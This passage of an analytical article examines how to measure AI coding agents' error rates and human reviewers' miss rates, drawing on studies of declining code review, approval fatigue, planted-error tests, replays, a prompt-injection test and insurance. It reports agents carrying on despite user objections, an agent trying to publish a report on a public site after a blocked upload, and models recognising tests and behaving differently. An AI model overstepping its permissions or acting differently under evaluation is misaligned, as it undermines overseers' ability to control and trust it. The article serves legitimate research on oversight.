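| Completed task | Tasks differ greatly in difficulty and possible harm |

Suppose an old agent takes 50 actions to fix a bug and a new one takes 10, and each makes one serious error per 100 bugs. Measured per action, the new agent appears five times as dangerous, although it fixes bugs just as safely. Turns vary even more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

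For most purposes, the best unit is a completed task of a defined type, such as fixing a reported bug in a payment system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests measuring the hazard per opportunity as well as the rate of failed tasks. For accidental deletions, each command that deletes something would be an opportunity. With both numbers, an analyst can tell whether an agent handles deletions badly or just deletes things more often.

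Harms need to be counted separately by severity, because an agent's error can mean anything from an overwritten scratch file to the leak of a company's entire source code. That range is much wider than in car crashes. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify nearly a million agent actions and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. A single overall error rate would therefore mostly describe actions that somebody could undo.

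### When the output doubles

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a company's software, and 40 contain serious errors. Reviewers catch 30, and 10 reach users. The company then doubles the agent's output without hiring more reviewers. The existing reviewers now have less time for each change and catch only half the errors.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Serious errors | 40 | 80 |
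| Caught by reviewers | 30 (75%) | 40 (50%) |
| Reaching users | 10 | 40 |
| Caught per 1,000 changes | 30 | 20 |
| Reaching users per 1,000 changes | 10 | 20 |

The agent's error rate is unchanged, but doubling its output quadruples the harm to users. A manager who tracked only the reviewers' rejection rate would see it fall by a third and might conclude that the agent had improved. To keep the number of serious errors reaching users at 10, the agent would have to make only 20 in 2,000 changes, a quarter of its present rate.

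### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labeled about 90% of them as written by AI. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) did not rise.

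Code review changed much more.

| Share of pull requests with | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company's total volume had roughly tripled, so the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

If reviewers who write comments catch more errors than those who only click "approve", the human miss rate probably rose. The revert rate could have stayed flat because the AI made fewer errors per change than people had, because automated reviewers caught errors that people no longer caught, or because reverts are a poor measure of harm. The study can't separate these explanations.

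Reverts are at best an incomplete measure, because someone has to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is easier than fixing it. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or new. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, which is some evidence against a surge in obvious defects.

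The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays flat or falls. Per developer, reverts rose 40% and all pull requests rose 80%, so the share that were reverts fell by about a fifth. If each revert followed a problem for users, users had more problems. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the earlier and later shares are based on changes of different sizes.

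Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. For changes with no trace of AI, the figure was 46%, though this group probably includes some AI code that the detection methods missed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review, though someone may have read the code without leaving a record.

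### What approvals and interruptions reveal

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. The company suggests that many people approve actions by reflex.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove this. If 3% of the requests are bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. A reviewer who denied 3% of requests at random would have the same approval rate but miss 97% of the bad ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving instead of growing trust.

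Interruptions are just as ambiguous. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without any approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who stay for hundreds of sessions may have been different from the start than those who gave up.

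In about a third of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Counting interruptions, like counting test drivers' disengagements, shows little about how much harm people prevented.

Some attempts to intervene also fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified incidents in which people and agents failed together. In 60 of 695 cases, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it. In 25 of the 42 incidents where an intervention failed with a less autonomous agent, the agent had carried on or gone further despite the user's objection. These errors count towards m because nobody corrected them in time, even though the user was paying attention.

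Incident reports can show how human review fails, but not how often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge, so at least six reports involved both problems. An analyst can't calculate a miss rate from these counts without knowing how many actions people reviewed successfully.

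### Comparing like tasks

Drivers can make automation look safer than it is by taking over on difficult roads, but the bias may be the opposite with agents. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If complex tasks produce more errors, unattended work would have more errors even if human approval prevented none of them. At He and colleagues' company, the "AI" label may instead have gone to safer changes, which would make the AI look better.

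A fair comparison would therefore use the same type of task in the same code, with the same version of the model. Keeping the version the same is hard. Three major models came out during He and colleagues' study, and the researchers couldn't separate the models' effects from the general growth in AI use. A made-up release date that they added as a check appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

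Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode using sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto ones. These rates don't show which mode is safer, because they are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 500 manual ones and 2,000 auto ones. About 32 manual sessions and 48 auto sessions would be harmful, so the order would reverse. Comparing the modes' safety requires the number of flagged and unflagged sessions in each, and some assurance that people used both modes for similar work.

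### Planting known errors

To measure m directly, researchers can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. This also helps them estimate the number of real errors that nobody noticed. If reviewers catch 75% of planted errors and have caught 30 real ones, and both are equally hard to spot, the real total is

30 / 0.75 = 40

so 10 got through. An analyst could learn this before any user complained. But a test with 40 planted errors, of which reviewers caught 30, would leave a 95% interval for the catch rate of about 60% to 86%, so the real total could be anywhere from 35 to 50. The researchers would also have to remove any planted errors that the reviewers missed before the software went into use.

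Anthropic ran a large test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. It also ran the same commands through auto mode.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

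The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so adding the testers helped very little. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Because the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands, treating their misses as independent would slightly overestimate the benefit of having both.

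The testers' miss rate of 86% may not apply to people at work, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving a bad command. A developer who saw a command aimed at her company's customer database might check it more carefully. The catch rates also don't account for false alarms, so a program that blocked every command would score 100%. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people for approval every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

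Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fading vigilance, which also occurs in driving, would explain this decline. But testers who approve everything without reading get through more requests, so some of the decline may occur because they make up a larger share of the testers still active late in a session.

The miss rate also depends on the kind of error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code that passed them despite a silent defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defects.

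Automated reviewers have similar blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of planted bugs, depending on the bug and the model. They did worst when the code broke a specialized field's convention that a reader could not infer from the code alone, such as the correct way to interpolate interest rates.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of visible errors and 20% of silent ones. A test with equal numbers of both gives a miss rate of 45%. If 80% of the agent's real errors are silent, the miss rate at work is

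0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66%

To calculate this, researchers need to know how common silent errors are, which they can't learn from the record of caught errors. They could have experts examine a random sample of approved changes in detail, though this would cost much more per change than ordinary review.

### Running the work again without corrections

When a reviewer denies an agent's action, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The same is true when a test driver takes over from an automated car. With an agent, though, researchers can restore a copy of the files in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and let the agent continue without the correction. Models can behave differently on each run, so one replay isn't enough. If 6 of 20 replays end in serious harm, the correction prevented about 0.3 harmful outcomes on average. The sum of these fractions over all corrections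 estimates how many harmful outcomes the reviewer prevented.

The replay has to continue past the disputed action. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another way to do the task after a person denies a request, and the alternative may be better or worse. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked it.

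Sandboxes work best for tasks that involve only files and programs. If the agent negotiates by email, someone has to simulate the other person's replies, and the result depends on that simulation.

The agent may also recognize the sandbox as a test, which a car in a crash-avoidance trial cannot do. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that new models are losing some of the properties that make them possible to monitor. If a model is more careful when it recognizes a test, a sandbox will understate e.

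Researchers largely don't know how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's scoring indicated that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Tests that replay ordinary work instead of using invented scenarios should be harder to recognize, and researchers could then compare the model's error rate in these tests with its error rate on similar work outside the sandbox.

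### Assigning autonomy at random

A company could test the effect of changing how much freedom an agent has by randomly assigning each suitable task to approval or unattended mode, then counting the errors that reach users in each mode. Planted errors and replays do not measure this effect.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three permission systems in a simulated day of office and personal tasks. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Some approved each action, some had a model review them, and some set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The agent attempted the same 18 actions for everyone, including 7 that went beyond what the user had asked for.

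People who set rules blocked the fewest of these excessive actions, about 40%, compared with about 60% for people asked to approve each action and about 54% for automated review. The rules themselves let few excessive actions through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under this system, participants approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically.

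Because the agent followed a script, e was the same for everyone, and the differences reflect the three ways of supervising it. But the study can't show whether a real agent would behave differently with more freedom. The 60% catch rate is also far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, likely in part because more than a third of the actions were excessive, which gave participants frequent reminders to stay alert. Each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many safe ones. A test meant to predict behavior at work should include errors about as often as they occur there.

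The design of the request also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gave 80 reviewers one of four approval screens. Two screens contained the same facts, but one listed them chronologically and the other organized them around their combined consequences. Each reviewer judged 12 requests, some unsafe and some legitimate, so the study could measure both wrongful denials and approvals of unsafe requests.

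A trial of agents in a company could be small compared with trials of cars. It would need about 2,500 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the two rates in the worked example, 10 and 20 errors reaching users per 1,000 changes. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month. However, someone would have to find the errors, and a trial of this size would reveal almost nothing about a disaster that happens once in a million changes.

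### Scores for the agent and scores for the pair

The evaluations described so far measure different things.

| Evaluation | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Benchmark with no human help | The agent, on test tasks |
| Replay without corrections | The agent, on real tasks |
| Planted errors | The reviewer |
| Attack test with an automated check running | The agent and the check |
| Incidents, complaints and reverts | The agent and its reviewers |

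Companies usually keep people involved when they use agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A benchmark score for the agent alone is a poor guide to how the agent and its reviewers will perform together. The same paper describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. Perhaps the second better signalled when it was likely to be wrong.

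Attack tests have their own limits. Anthropic commissioned one on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file it reads. The test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the company's newest models with auto mode on. No person was involved, so the result describes the model and the automated check. If runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, the sample is effectively closer to 72, and the true success rate could be as high as about 4%.

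### How insurers treat agents

Insurers of AI agents have very few past claims to work from, compared with decades of claims for car insurers. The Reuters report *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes how companies including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their cyber policies. Most of these policies assume a security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can cause a loss using access that its owner deliberately gave it, with no attacker and perhaps no unauthorized access at the outset.

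Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of excluding AI. QBE still covers conventional cyber incidents that AI causes. Specialists such as Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL cover AI models that perform badly or produce false information. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for losses from an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision, and for losses that a single model causes at many companies at once. As with cars that share software, insuring more customers who use the same model doesn't spread the risk of simultaneous losses.

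Insurers are less willing to cover AI risk under other kinds of business insurance. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude AI risk. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported a divided market with no clear standard, in which policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

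Separating human from machine contributions matters more under these exclusions than in car insurance, where one policy covers both. Suppose an agent drafts a report with a wrong figure, an accountant approves it and a client loses money. The loss would not have happened without both errors. If the accountant's policy covers professional mistakes but excludes harm caused by AI, whether the insurer pays may depend on how a court interprets the exclusion, and knowing e and m would not settle that question.

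One start-up is trying something closer to telematics. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. Monitoring could give Harbor the exposure data that other insurers lack. But blocking actions also changes the risk, so Harbor's claims record would reflect the combined effect of the agent, the customer's staff and Harbor's software. Another insurer could not use that record to price cover for the same agent running without Harbor's checks.

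### What an evaluation should report

For the company that doubled its agent's output in the worked example, a useful evaluation would report:

- **Exposure:** 2,000 changes, broken down by type of task and mode, with the model version and dates.
- **Errors before review:** 40 serious errors per 1,000 changes, broken down by severity, and how the company found them.
- **Miss rate:** 50%, with its margin of error, the kinds of error planted and how often reviewers encountered one.
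- **Harm added by reviewers:** faulty edits, and legitimate actions whose denial caused damage.
- **Errors reaching users:** 40 in total and 20 per 1,000 changes, with their cost and how long the company looked for them.
- **Review effort:** changes per reviewer and time spent on each.
- **Test recognition:** how often the agent seemed to recognize a test, and its error rate when it did and when it didn't.

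Reporting e and m separately would let the company compare remedies. If reviewers had enough time to once again catch 75% of errors, the number reaching users would fall from 40 to 20. It would also fall to 20 if the agent made half as many errors and reviewers still caught half of them.
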